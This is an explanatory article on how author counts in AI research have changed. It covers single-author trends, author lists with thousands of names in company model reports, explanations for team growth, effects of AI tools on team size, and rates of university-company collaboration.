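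The median number of authors per paper changes slowly because it is almost always a whole number. It can stay at 4 for years while many teams grow from three to four authors or from five to seven, though both changes raise the mean.

The choice between mean and median also affects how subfields compare. In Maganur and Kejriwal's preprints, pooled over 2021–2025, the means were:

- 6.0 authors for language processing
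- 5.7 for computer vision
- 5.0 for machine learning

Language papers have the highest mean number of authors here, even though their median at the leading conferences is slightly below average. The most likely explanation is that a few very large projects raise the mean. The standard deviation for language preprints works out at about 15 authors, compared with 8 for machine learning. The difference in samples may also contribute, since most preprints never appear at the conferences that Li and colleagues studied.

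Differences in team size between subfields have been fairly stable at conferences. Web and search papers had on average 0.60 more authors than general AI papers in 2000–2004 and 0.59 more in 2020–2024. Li and colleagues describe the gaps as narrowing, but this one narrowed only as a proportion of team size.

### Papers with one author

In computing, single-author papers fell from half of all papers in the ACM proceedings in 1980 to 34% in 1990 and 11% in 2012. *The Demise of Single-Authored Publications in Computer Science* (2020) reports a share of 7.4% for 2018, using DBLP, which covers many more publishers. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had predicted in 1963 that such papers would die out by the 1980s.

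The share of papers with a single author was already lower in computing than elsewhere. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that in 2018 single-author papers made up 16% of all arXiv papers and 33% of the articles in OpenAlex, which also covers the humanities and social sciences.

Across arXiv, the share of papers with a single author fell every year from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 11.2% in 2025. It rose much faster in 2026.

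| Quarter | Single-author share, 2025 | Single-author share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| April–June | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| July–September | 11.1% | 17.0% |

Alsudais ruled out several ways the data could have produced this result. Of the single-author papers in an April 2022 copy of arXiv's records, 99.88% still had one author four years later, so the rise can't be explained by authors posting papers alone and adding colleagues later. A change in the mix of subjects can't explain it either, because the single-author share increased in all eight of arXiv's main subject areas. OpenAlex shows a similar turn, although its newest records are the least reliable.

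The share of computer science papers with a single author also began to rise again after a long decline. It fell by 8.9 percentage points between 2015 and 2024, then rose by 0.9 points in 2025 and another 2.0 in early 2026. By April 2026 it had regained about a third of the loss.

Matsui dates the turning point earlier than Alsudais does, to around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Matsui looked for a change in the slope, so a decline that only slowed would count, while Alsudais dates the reversal from when the share began to rise. The two findings are compatible because the fall in computer science had almost stopped by 2023.

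Neither study separates AI papers from the rest of computer science, so the size of the reversal within AI is unknown. Single-author papers could easily have become more common while the mean number of authors kept rising. If three papers in every hundred went from 5.5 authors to one, the mean would fall by about 0.14, less than its usual yearly increase in Maganur and Kejriwal's data. Their series also ends in 2025, before the steepest part of the rise in single-author papers.

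On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month. Alsudais points out that a team can divide its submissions among its members, while someone who works alone can't. A fall in the single-author share after that date might therefore reflect the rule more than any change in how people work.

### Do accepted papers have more authors?

*ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) compares mean team size by review decision at the three machine learning conferences. Most accepted papers are presented as posters, and fewer are chosen as spotlights or for full talks (orals).

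| Conference | Rejected | Poster | Spotlight | Oral | Rejected papers in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 4.46 | 5.01 | 5.47 | 5.46 | 17,379 |
| NeurIPS | 5.07 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 5.00 | 1,213 |
| ICML | 4.59 | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.18 | 185 |

Accepted ICLR papers have a mean of 5.08 authors, about 0.6 more than rejected papers, when posters, spotlights and orals are weighted by the number of papers in each group. The median is 4 for both rejected papers and posters, and 5 for spotlights and orals.

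NeurIPS seems to show the opposite, but its public rejected papers are a poor sample. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid main-track submissions and 5,290 acceptances, leaving about 16,300 that were not accepted. Paper Copilot's statistics page, *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, lists only 251 rejections, about 1.5% of that number. Authors who let a rejected paper stay public may not be typical.

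The dates also make it hard to compare accepted and rejected papers. The accepted NeurIPS papers go back to 1987, when teams were about a third of their present size, which lowers the mean for accepted papers. If the public rejections are mostly recent, they will have more authors for that reason alone. ICML has even fewer rejected papers in the data, so neither conference allows a fair comparison.

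ICLR's figures also pool papers from 2013 to 2026, without a separate mean for 2026. But timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap between accepted and rejected papers. Even if author counts grew as quickly as they did in the arXiv preprints, accepted papers would have to be about two years newer on average to account for it, and ICLR accepts and rejects papers every year.

Older evidence is consistent with the ICLR data. Blackburn and colleagues compared ten leading computing conferences with other events in the same subfields in 2012. The leading conference had more authors per paper on average in all ten cases, although two of the differences could easily have been due to chance. Across the ten, the median was 3.8 authors per paper at the leading conferences and 3.5 for their subfields.

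None of these comparisons controls for the authors' experience, funding or institution, so they don't show that adding an author would improve a paper's chances. Larger groups may do better work because more people contribute, or well-funded laboratories may have both larger teams and stronger papers.

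## Why do some AI papers have hundreds or thousands of authors?

Very long author lists are rare in AI. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) covers 9,734 AI papers from 2008 to 2017, and only 116 (1.2%) had more than ten authors. Information scientists call the extreme cases "hyperauthorship". *Will open science change authorship for good?* (2022) cites a 2001 article on the subject by Blaise Cronin, whose title includes the question of whether hyperauthorship is "a postmodern perversion or evidence of a structural shift".

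Long author lists in AI come mainly from company reports on large models, open collaborations that build datasets or models, and papers that credit everyone who entered a competition or contributed to a benchmark.

### Company reports on large models

The longest author lists are in company reports. Language Log's 2024 blog post *AI Hyperauthorship* counted 533 names in Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models. Google's report on its own models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), had 3,295, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. Reports on narrower projects have fewer names. Tencent's *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), on speech recognition, lists 63 people, and Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) lists 43, not counting sponsors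 and people who are only thanked.

| Year | Paper | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, the image recognition paper from Toronto | 3 |
| 2017 | The Transformer, the design behind most language models | 8 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | 31 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 533 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 3,295 |
| 2026 | DiffusionGemma | 43 |
| 2026 | Hy ASR 3.0 | 63 |

The table covers well-known or recent papers rather than a representative sample, so it doesn't measure a trend. Papers on general-purpose models still seem to have long author lists in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists names alphabetically by first name, and the first 86 only reach J.

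Some AI papers have hundreds or thousands of authors partly because a large model takes many people to build. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the training several times an hour, so engineers wrote software that let it continue on fewer chips. Other staff prepared data, ran safety tests, or worked on audio and video. Researchers writing an ordinary AI paper usually rely on hardware and software that other people built, and they don't list those people as authors.

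The length of an author list also depends on whom a company decides to include. Meta listed 222 "core contributors", who had worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, and 311 "contributors", who had worked on it for at least a fifth. Listing only the core contributors would have cut the list by more than half. Google itself has used a narrower rule. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2025) lists only team members who contributed directly to the report, and thanks the Gemini team, the computing team and several others in the acknowledgements.

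Companies may also list authors who did very little. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* describes a worry about "gift" authorship, in which researchers add a senior colleague who contributed too little, or junior colleagues add each other to their papers to help their careers. It's unclear how common this is in model reports. A time threshold like Meta's offers some protection against it, but measures only how long people worked on a project, not what they did.

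### Datasets, benchmarks and competitions

Li and colleagues give three examples of unusually long author lists in their conference data. The first is the paper on the ROOTS corpus, which has 54 authors. The corpus, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in many languages, came from BigScience, an open collaboration between universities and companies in several countries. A project like this has no single employer, so authorship is one of the few rewards its organisers can offer.

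GEMv2, a benchmark for testing how well models generate text in many languages, has 77 authors. Li and colleagues attribute this to the amount of engineering needed to collect and clean the data, write the evaluation rules, and build baseline systems for comparison. Contributors can do much of this work separately, so each new dataset may bring its own group of authors.

The third example, *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023), is a vision paper with 100 authors. It studies 80 biomedical imaging competitions from 2021 and surveyed their organisers, participants and winners. Li and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a challenge summary, a type of paper that typically lists every member of the participating teams. Half of the participants surveyed said they entered a challenge partly to be named on its publication, while only 16% said that prize money mattered.

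The figure of 100 is also too low, because the paper's title page has at least 107 names. It probably reflects the 100-author limit on OpenAlex searches, which also hides some affiliations. If the limit applies to all their data, a conference paper with 1,000 authors would appear to have 100, and their means would be slightly too low.

### What the roles and the order of names mean

Most of the recent company reports group people by role, but each does so in its own way. Yin and colleagues list 25 core contributors, three of them marked as project leaders, and 38 other contributors. Knutsen and colleagues list 20 core contributors, 8 contributors, 11 people who worked on the fine-tuning framework, 4 leads, and 10 "sponsors", including Google executives Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean. A researcher could reasonably record 20 authors for this second report by counting only the core contributors,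 43 by counting everyone except the sponsors, or 53 by including the sponsors.

*K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) groups people by the work they did, so the same name can appear several times. Its three groups for training data have 58 entries but only 35 different people, seven of whom are in all three groups. A program that counted entries would overcount the people in these groups by about two-thirds.

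Removing repeated names, as Maganur and Kejriwal do, can undercount authors. The bibliography of *EverMine* (2026) cites a DeepSeek report whose author list has "Xinyu Yang" twice in a row. If these are two people, removing the repeated name would count them as one. The same entry begins with "DeepSeek-AI" and a colon, separated by commas, so a program that simply splits the list at commas would count the company and the colon as authors.

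Some author lists include people whose jobs most readers wouldn't consider research. The "Author List" in *Orca* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) includes four people for product and operations, two for brand management and nine expert consultants. These people may have been essential to releasing the model, but counting them makes the research team look larger than it was.

The first author of a typical AI paper did most of the work, but this is often untrue when the author list is long. DeepSeek's list is alphabetical, with an asterisk beside people who have left. The first initials of the first 43 people listed in the Gemini 2.5 report spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash", as researcher David Ha noticed. The first author can also change. A reference to the Llama 3 report quoted by Language Log starts with Abhimanyu Dubey, while the one in the Gemini 2.5 report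 starts with A. Grattafiori. Studies that use the first author's institution to decide who led a paper will get arbitrary results for reports like these.

### When only the company's name appears

The Gemini 2.5 report lists "Gemini Team, Google" as its author on the title page and gives the individual names after the references. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does the same, with "Gemma Team, Google DeepMind" on the first page. A paper's author count in a dataset therefore depends on which part of the record a program reads.

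| What a program reads in the Gemini 2.5 report | Authors it would record |
|---|---|
| All the individual names | 3,295 |
| The first 100 individual names | 100 |
| The title page, split at the comma | 2 |
| The title page, as one group | 1 |
| The title page, after removing institutions | 0 |

Maganur and Kejriwal's program removes institution names, but it reads arXiv's author field, not the title page. It would find individual authors if the uploader had entered them, and might find none if the field contained only the company.

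Citations can show an organisation's name as all or part of a person's name. The reference list in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits one article to "K. Lu and T. M. Lab", where "T. M. Lab" is the company Thinking Machines Lab. It also gives the first author of Google's Gemma 2 report as "G. T. M. Riviere", apparently because "Gemma Team" became two extra initials.

Some AI projects don't publish a paper. *DeepSeek-V4* cites the MiniMax-M2 model through a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and one of OpenAI's reasoning models through the company's website. Bibliometric databases generally don't cover such pages, so a project that employed hundreds of people may add no papers or authors to the count. This gap matters more as companies become more secretive.

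### How a few long lists change the mean

Maganur and Kejriwal's figures for 2024 show the effect of long lists on averages.

| Sector | Papers | Mean authors | Standard error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 15,027 | 4.64 | 0.02 | about 3 |
| Industry only | 1,902 | 8.04 | 0.78 | about 34 |

The last column again follows from the standard errors. Industry's standard error is about 33 times as large as academia's. Industry has fewer papers, which accounts for a factor of 2.8, and its author counts vary much more, which accounts for the rest.

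A few papers could be responsible for nearly all of this variation. One industry paper with about 1,485 authors would be enough, and the other industry papers would then average 7.3 authors. Seven papers with as many authors as the Llama 3 report would account for most of it, and the others would then average 6.1. Maganur and Kejriwal don't publish the full distribution, so either is possible. Without these very large papers, industry papers would still average more authors than academic ones, but the gap would shrink from 3.4 authors to 2.7 in the first case or 1.5 in the second.

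The next table shows how much the 2024 means would rise with one extra paper.

| Authors on the extra paper | Rise in industry mean | Rise in mean of all 33,061 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 533 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 3,295 | 1.73 | 0.10 |

Adding one report with 3,295 authors would raise the mean number of authors on industry papers by more than the mean for all papers rose between 2021 and 2025. If a database recorded the company as the only author, adding the same report would lower the industry mean by 0.004.

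The median would almost certainly stay the same, because even 20 such papers would move the middle of the sorted list by only ten places out of more than 1,900.

Long author lists affect the mean less in some other collections. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) found a mean of 5.7 authors in 2,394 highly cited journal articles. The longest list, with 225 authors, adds only about 0.09 to that mean.

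### Particle physics and contribution statements

Physicists were writing papers with thousands of authors well before AI companies were. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, from two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, has 5,154 authors. Names and institutions take up 24 of its 33 pages. (The overall record is 15,025 authors, on a 2021 paper by two international surgery groups.)

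Roger W. Moore explains in a Slashdot comment that these physics experiments need a detector as tall as a 14-storey building and millions of lines of software. A few thousand people build and run the equipment, and nobody could do the research without them. Work on large AI models is divided in a similar way, since a small group may write the report but depend on many others for the data and computing systems.

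Large physics collaborations normally list all their qualified members on every physics paper, so the same thousands of names recur many times a year, while an AI company usually publishes one main report for each model family. Physics collaborations also include many universities and laboratories. Under full counting, each institution on the Higgs paper gets a credit, but Google gets only one for the Gemini report, even though both papers have thousands of authors.

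One response to long author lists is to define authorship more strictly. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to make a substantial contribution to the research, help to draft or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and accept responsibility for the work. It's hard to see how 3,295 people could all have helped to draft or critically revise one paper. Under this rule, most of them would move to the acknowledgements.

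Another proposal is to keep the long list but state what each person did. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, which many journals now use, has 14 standard roles, including software, data curation, supervision and writing the original draft. Authors can also mark whether someone's part was leading, equal or supporting. Standard roles would make AI reports easier to compare, because each company currently defines "core contributor" in its own way. But a broad role such as "software" would cover both someone who built the training system and someone who fixed a small bug.

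Unlike CRediT, Meta's time thresholds give a rough measure of labour. If the thresholds refer to full-time work, the 222 core contributors did at least as much work as 148 people working full-time for the whole project, and the 311 contributors did at least as much as 62. Together, the 533 people named did at least the work of about 210 full-time workers.

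## Why has the typical team grown, and do AI tools shrink it?

Papers with hundreds of authors are too rare to explain why the typical AI team has grown. Researchers have four main explanations for that growth, and each implies that something else should have changed too.

| Explanation | What else should have happened |
|---|---|
| Projects need more knowledge | Researchers specialise more and make their first contribution later in life |
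| Experiments and engineering cost more | Teams grow fastest where the work needs large models or datasets |
| Remote collaboration is cheaper | Teams spread across more institutions |
| Researchers grant authorship more freely | Each person appears on more papers and does less on each |

### Knowledge, cost and distance

The economist Benjamin Jones set out the first explanation, the "burden of knowledge", in 2009. As a field advances, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists need one another to finish a project. In US patent records, Jones found that inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams.

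AI papers fit part of this account. Between 1983 and 2023, the number of authors and references per paper rose in a dozen long-running AI journals and conferences. Longer reference lists may mean that researchers need to know more, but search engines may also have made papers easier to find, or reviewers may expect more citations. A stronger test would be whether AI researchers have also become more specialised and begun publishing at an older age.

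The long history of team growth suggests a general cause. Larivière and colleagues found that single-author papers fell from 87% of the natural and medical sciences literature in 1900 to 7% in 2011. They cite an earlier finding that 70% of chemistry papers already had more than one author by the end of the Second World War. Email and expensive computer chips can't have started this trend, although they may have kept it going.

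Rising costs may explain why teams at companies, which train most of the largest models, grew faster. But university teams grew too, and most of them don't train models on that scale, so cost is probably only part of the answer.

The evidence that long-distance collaboration made teams larger is mixed. In the natural and medical sciences, the share of papers with only one institutional address fell from 70% in 1973 to just over 30% in 2011. Cheaper communication could explain this, but larger teams would also be more likely to span several institutions without it. In most AI subfields, the share of author pairs based in different countries has fallen since the early 2010s while teams kept growing. Missing affiliations may exaggerate that fall, but the trend gives little reason to think that long-distance collaboration drove the recent growth.

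### Researchers with dozens of papers a year

The fourth explanation is about rewards. If a hiring committee gives every coauthor full credit for a paper, two researchers who add each other to their papers both gain. Derek de Solla Price and Donald Beaver joked in 1966 that collaboration was a way to get papers out of "people who have less than a whole paper in them".

In *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, Azad and Banu (2024) looked for very prolific authors in 87,137 papers from 11 leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2023. One person had more than 80 papers at these conferences in 2023 alone. At CVPR that year, about 1% of authors had five or more papers, and over half of the papers had at least one of these authors. Azad and Banu doubt that anyone can contribute substantially to each of 25 papers at one conference in a year, as the ACM's authorship rules would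 require.

These figures measure how often prolific people appear on papers, not how much of the work they do. Someone who supervises a large laboratory may help plan every project or may do little more than provide funding. The fixed threshold of five papers also becomes easier to reach as conferences grow. If a conference accepts four times as many papers, a researcher who keeps the same share of them goes from two papers to eight.

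Azad and Banu contrast CVPR with IJCAI, which limits each author to eight submissions a year. Prolific authors were on less than 3% of IJCAI's papers in recent years. The cap may have encouraged more balanced participation, as Azad and Banu suggest, but it also makes a low share nearly automatic. They set the threshold for a prolific author at five papers because someone with eight submissions would rarely have more than five accepted.

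IJCAI's cap could still provide a test of whether freely granted authorship drives team growth. If it does, IJCAI's teams should have grown more slowly than those at similar conferences after the cap took effect. Azad and Banu don't report authors per paper, and Li and colleagues combine IJCAI with AAAI, so their published figures don't allow this comparison.

Papers per author and authors per paper can both rise without any padding of author lists. The next table shows how, using six researchers who produce six papers a year.

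| How they work | Authors per paper | Papers per author |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs write two papers each | 2 | 2 |
| Each pair also adds the names of another pair that did nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone specialises and does one real task on each of four papers | 4 | 4 |

The second and third cases look identical in a database, even though in one the extra author credits reflect no real contribution, and in the other the researchers have reorganised their work and may be writing better papers.

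The number of different people per paper is more informative, and it is one in all three cases because adding one another's names doesn't bring in new people. In the ACM proceedings, a rise in this ratio accounted for most of the growth in team size between 1990 and 2012. Swapping names among established authors therefore can't explain most of that growth, but adding people who would otherwise have had no papers could.

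### Do larger teams do different work?

Papers by larger teams tend to receive more citations. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi showed this in 2007 using about 20 million papers and 2 million patents, and found that the advantage of teams over solo authors had grown over time. Larivière and colleagues traced the pattern back to 1900. In the natural and medical sciences, average citations rose as the number of authors increased to about 45, then levelled off.

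Larivière and colleagues still found an advantage for larger teams after they removed all self-citations, since 20 authors can cite their own paper more often than one can, and compared papers only within the same speciality and year. They also found diminishing returns. As teams grew everywhere, papers needed more authors to reach the same relative impact. As with acceptance at conferences, this doesn't show that adding an author causes the difference.

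Citations also don't distinguish between a paper that extends existing work and one that replaces it. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to separate the two in more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. For each paper, their disruption index is:

D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

- a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
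- c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper without also citing the work it was based on, which Wu and colleagues interpret as disruption. They found that small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

The main criticism is that the index also depends on how people cite and how complete the database is. Suppose eight later papers cite the same article, and only the article's recorded reference list changes.

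| References recorded for the article | a | b | c | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 3 | 5 | 42 | −0.04 |
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A longer reference list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, so b and c rise and the disruption score falls. If large teams write longer reference lists, list length alone could explain some of their lower scores. An article with no recorded references gets the maximum score, even if the work is ordinary.

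Both problems are likely to affect AI. Reference lists have grown along with teams, and databases often have incomplete records of conference papers. Many AI papers also cite a few famous ones, such as the paper that introduced the Transformer. Citing such a paper makes c very large and pushes the score towards zero, even if the new paper is highly original. There seems to be no convincing test of team size and disruption on AI papers alone, so the finding for science as a whole may or may not apply to AI.

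### Teams that use AI as a research tool

If teams grew because projects needed more skills and labour, AI that supplies some of both might shrink them. The largest estimate comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They trained a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences used AI methods, based on their titles and abstracts. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75%. Its F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.875 on an expert-labelled sample.

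| Average number per paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −0.90 |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −0.43 |
| All authors | 6.90 | 5.57 | −1.33 (19%) |

Junior scientists account for about two-thirds of the gap in team size. Hao and colleagues count scientists as junior until they have led a project, which in practice means being the last author on a paper. They found that scientists who use AI reach this stage 1.37 years sooner, so some of the missing junior scientists may have been counted as established. This can't explain why the whole team is smaller.

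The papers go back to 1980, and the common methods include older statistical techniques and image recognition networks, so most of this evidence isn't about chatbots. A project that applies such a method to existing data may never have needed people to run a laboratory experiment. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, which supports this reading. So the gap of 1.33 authors could reflect the kind of project more than AI's effect on any given team.

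They also excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. Their result describes biologists and physicists who use AI, so it can't be applied directly to AI researchers.

### Teams that use AI to write

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, studied the use of AI in writing instead. They analysed the full text of 144,930 papers with at least two authors, published in the PLoS journals and the Nature Portfolio between 2020 and 2025. For each paper, they estimated the proportion of the text that a language model had substantially changed.

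They then compared high- and low-scoring papers that appeared after ChatGPT's release. They matched each high-scoring paper with a low-scoring one in the same journal and discipline, using 12 characteristics of the first and last authors, including the size of their previous teams.

| Publisher | Matched pairs | Authors, high AI score | Authors, low AI score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLoS | 11,892 | 5.81 | 6.07 | −0.25 |
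| Nature Portfolio | 1,581 | 8.50 | 8.76 | −0.26 |

Only the PLoS difference is statistically significant. But the two differences are almost the same size, so the weaker Nature result probably reflects its smaller sample.

The score is an imperfect measure of AI use. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for a high score so that 5% of papers from before ChatGPT would exceed it. If the same proportion of later papers written without AI also exceeded it, up to a fifth of the high-scoring PLoS papers and nearly half of the high-scoring Nature papers could be false positives. Such errors would usually make the measured gap too small.

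Even an accurate score couldn't show whether AI allows a team to manage with fewer people or small teams use AI more because they have fewer people to share the writing. Zhang and colleagues also cite research suggesting an opposite effect, in which AI-related resources move towards larger teams.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 816 scientists in which those who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to use it for other research tasks. A team with a high writing score may therefore also have used AI for coding or analysis, but some teams will have used it only to correct their English.

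Zheng and colleagues' own results, mostly from biomedical research, appear to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. Scientists whose papers had strong signs of AI writing had moderately more collaborators than similar scientists from 2023 on, but about as many before then. These figures count each scientist's collaborators over a year, though, not the authors on each paper. Someone who works with different people on each project can gain collaborators while working in smaller teams.

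### What changed after ChatGPT

Other researchers have compared papers from before and after late 2022 without measuring AI use. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, examined articles in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that covers many sciences. The mean number of authors fell from 6.54 in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025 when the first author worked in a country without an English-speaking majority, but stayed at 6.61 when the first author worked in an English-speaking country.

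This is what one would expect if some teams had relied on a colleague for help with English and no longer needed to. The share of papers in the first group with a co-author in an English-speaking country also fell, from 17.8% in 2019 to 12.2% in 2025. (Ben-Zion and colleagues describe this as 36% less likely, but that is the fall in the odds. The share itself fell by 31%.)

A change in who publishes in the journal may explain some of the fall in team size. Asia's share of the first group rose from 51% to 65% between 2022 and 2025. If papers led from Asia had one author fewer than the others, this shift would lower the mean by 0.14, or about 30% of the fall. Explaining the whole fall would require a difference of more than three authors, which seems unlikely. Political tension and changes in research funding may also have contributed.

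A team can also keep all its members and divide the work differently. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) uses contribution statements from 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers, which assign authors to the standard CRediT roles. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people worked on each task than expected from the earlier trend, especially developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Each person also took on a narrower range of tasks.

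Bianchini and Coroama suggest that a researcher with a language model needs less help from colleagues on a task and can hand over work with less explanation. The changes were concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together, which fits the idea that established groups are slower to change their habits. Teams in this sample became slightly smaller after 2022, which is evidence against the explanation that roles narrowed because teams were adding people who did very little. They don't attribute that decrease directly to AI.

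The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because *PLOS ONE* is also one of the PLoS journals that Zhang and colleagues used. A change in the journal's policies or in who publishes there could affect all three studies.

### Working alone with AI

Zhang and colleagues, and Bianchini and Coroama, left out single-author papers, so they would miss a team that shrank from two people to one. Matsui studied solo papers and found that new researchers only partly explained their recovery after 2022. People who had previously published only with others also became more likely to publish alone than the earlier trend implied.

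The subjects of the solo papers also fit the idea that AI was replacing co-authors. Researchers who published alone stayed close to their earlier joint work but covered a roughly 23% narrower range of topics than researchers who published with others, and solo papers shifted towards computational subjects. Solo authorship recovered strongly in computer science and psychology but hardly at all in chemistry and physics, where a chatbot can't operate the equipment. These findings are still correlations, and the recovery was largest among preprints, which may include many low-quality papers that took little effort to produce.

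None of these studies isolates AI research, where the average team was still growing in 2025. AI tools could be making these teams smaller than they would otherwise be without stopping the growth. If the PLoS gap of 0.25 authors were entirely causal and applied to every AI paper, it would cancel less than one year of growth at the recent rate in Maganur and Kejriwal's preprints.

Papers written largely by AI agents are harder still to find in author lists, because publishers generally don't accept a model as an author. Matsui's paper lists one author, who thanks two of Anthropic's Claude models for help with the analysis code and the text. A person who supervised dozens of agents on a whole project would look the same in a database as someone who did all the work alone. The steep rise in single-author arXiv papers during 2026 may partly reflect projects done with agents, but there seems to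 be no reliable count of them.

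## How often do different institutions, and universities and companies, write papers together?

Most AI papers in the large databases come from a single institution, but the share from two or more institutions grew for decades. Papers written jointly by a university and a company are less common. Estimates of their share range from 5% to 28%, depending on the collection of papers and the method, and it's unclear whether the share has risen or fallen since 2021.

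### Papers from more than one institution

*Understanding Team Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence from the perspective of Geographic Distance* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined 1.58 million AI publications in Microsoft Academic Graph. The share with more than one institution rose from 3% in 1951 to 38.4% in 2019. Single-institution papers eventually levelled off at about 65,000 a year, while the number of multi-institution papers kept growing. Among multi-institution papers, those with two institutions were always the most common, but nearly half of those published after 2010 seem to have had three or more.

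The true share for 2019 was probably higher than 38.4%, because Tang and colleagues removed papers with no affiliations but kept papers where only some were missing. If the database lists an affiliation for only one of two authors, a collaboration between two universities looks like a paper from a single university. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, examined AI papers in the same database and found no affiliation for more than half of the authors, although only about a quarter of papers had none at all.

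More recent evidence covers only research involving large language models. Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, collected 59,293 such papers and measured how widely each paper's authors were spread across institutions, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is each institution's share of the paper's authors. For a paper with five authors, H is 0 if all five work at one university, 0.72 if four work at one and the fifth at another, and 1.52 if two work at one institution, two at a second and one at a third.

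In computer science, average entropy rose after ChatGPT's release, while a comparison group of general machine learning papers changed little. In most fields, though, the middle value stayed at 0, so at least half of the papers came from one institution. (Li, Dinh and colleagues call this value the mean, but a mean of 0 would require every paper to come from one institution.)

They also estimate that ChatGPT's release caused some of the increase in computer science. This is harder to accept because research topics changed at the same time. Many of the earlier papers were about BERT, and many of the later ones were about chatbots. Also, only about half of the papers had complete institutional data.

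### One person with two employers

If a professor who also works part-time for a company lists both employers on a paper, a database will count the paper as a collaboration between a university and a company, even if nobody else at the company took part.

Internships can make counts of joint university-company papers too high or too low. A doctoral student who spends a summer at a company may list the company, the university or both. Listing both makes the paper count as joint because of one person's affiliations, while listing only the company leaves the university out of the record.

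Authors with posts at both a university and a company seem too rare to explain most papers that list both kinds of institution. Färber and Tampakis found only 18 papers, out of about 77,000, with an author affiliated with both. All 18 had other authors from one of the two sectors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of 22 million articles from all the sciences, in which fewer than 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university and a company. The rate could be higher in AI, where companies compete for professors. There seems to be no comparable count of internships.

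*The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies in language research, had annotators look up each author and use a separate label to record both employers of anyone with two posts. But the instructions ask where the author works now, so authors who changed jobs after publication may again be recorded under the wrong employer.

Some ties between academics and companies also don't appear in author affiliations. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that, at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019, roughly 15% to 20% of the papers written only by academics acknowledged support from industry, such as a grant. Studies of mixed authorship count these papers as purely academic.

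### How common are mixed papers?

Bosten and Kleinberg extracted affiliations from the PDFs of 58,687 papers on language processing. About 28% had at least one company author, but fewer than 3% had only company authors, so about 25% were mixed, with both company and non-company authors. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, also used PDFs and found a much lower share at AAAI and IJCAI, where 1,919 of 20,549 papers (9.3%) were mixed.

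| Papers | Mixed share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI journals and conferences, from 2012 | 5% | Färber and Tampakis |
| AAAI and IJCAI, 2010–2023 | 9% | Yamauchi and Katsurai |
| Language processing, 2000–2024 | 25% | Bosten and Kleinberg |
| cs.AI preprints, 2021–2025, as recorded | 17–22% | Maganur and Kejriwal |
| The same preprints, with unknown papers reassigned | 25–28% | Maganur and Kejriwal |

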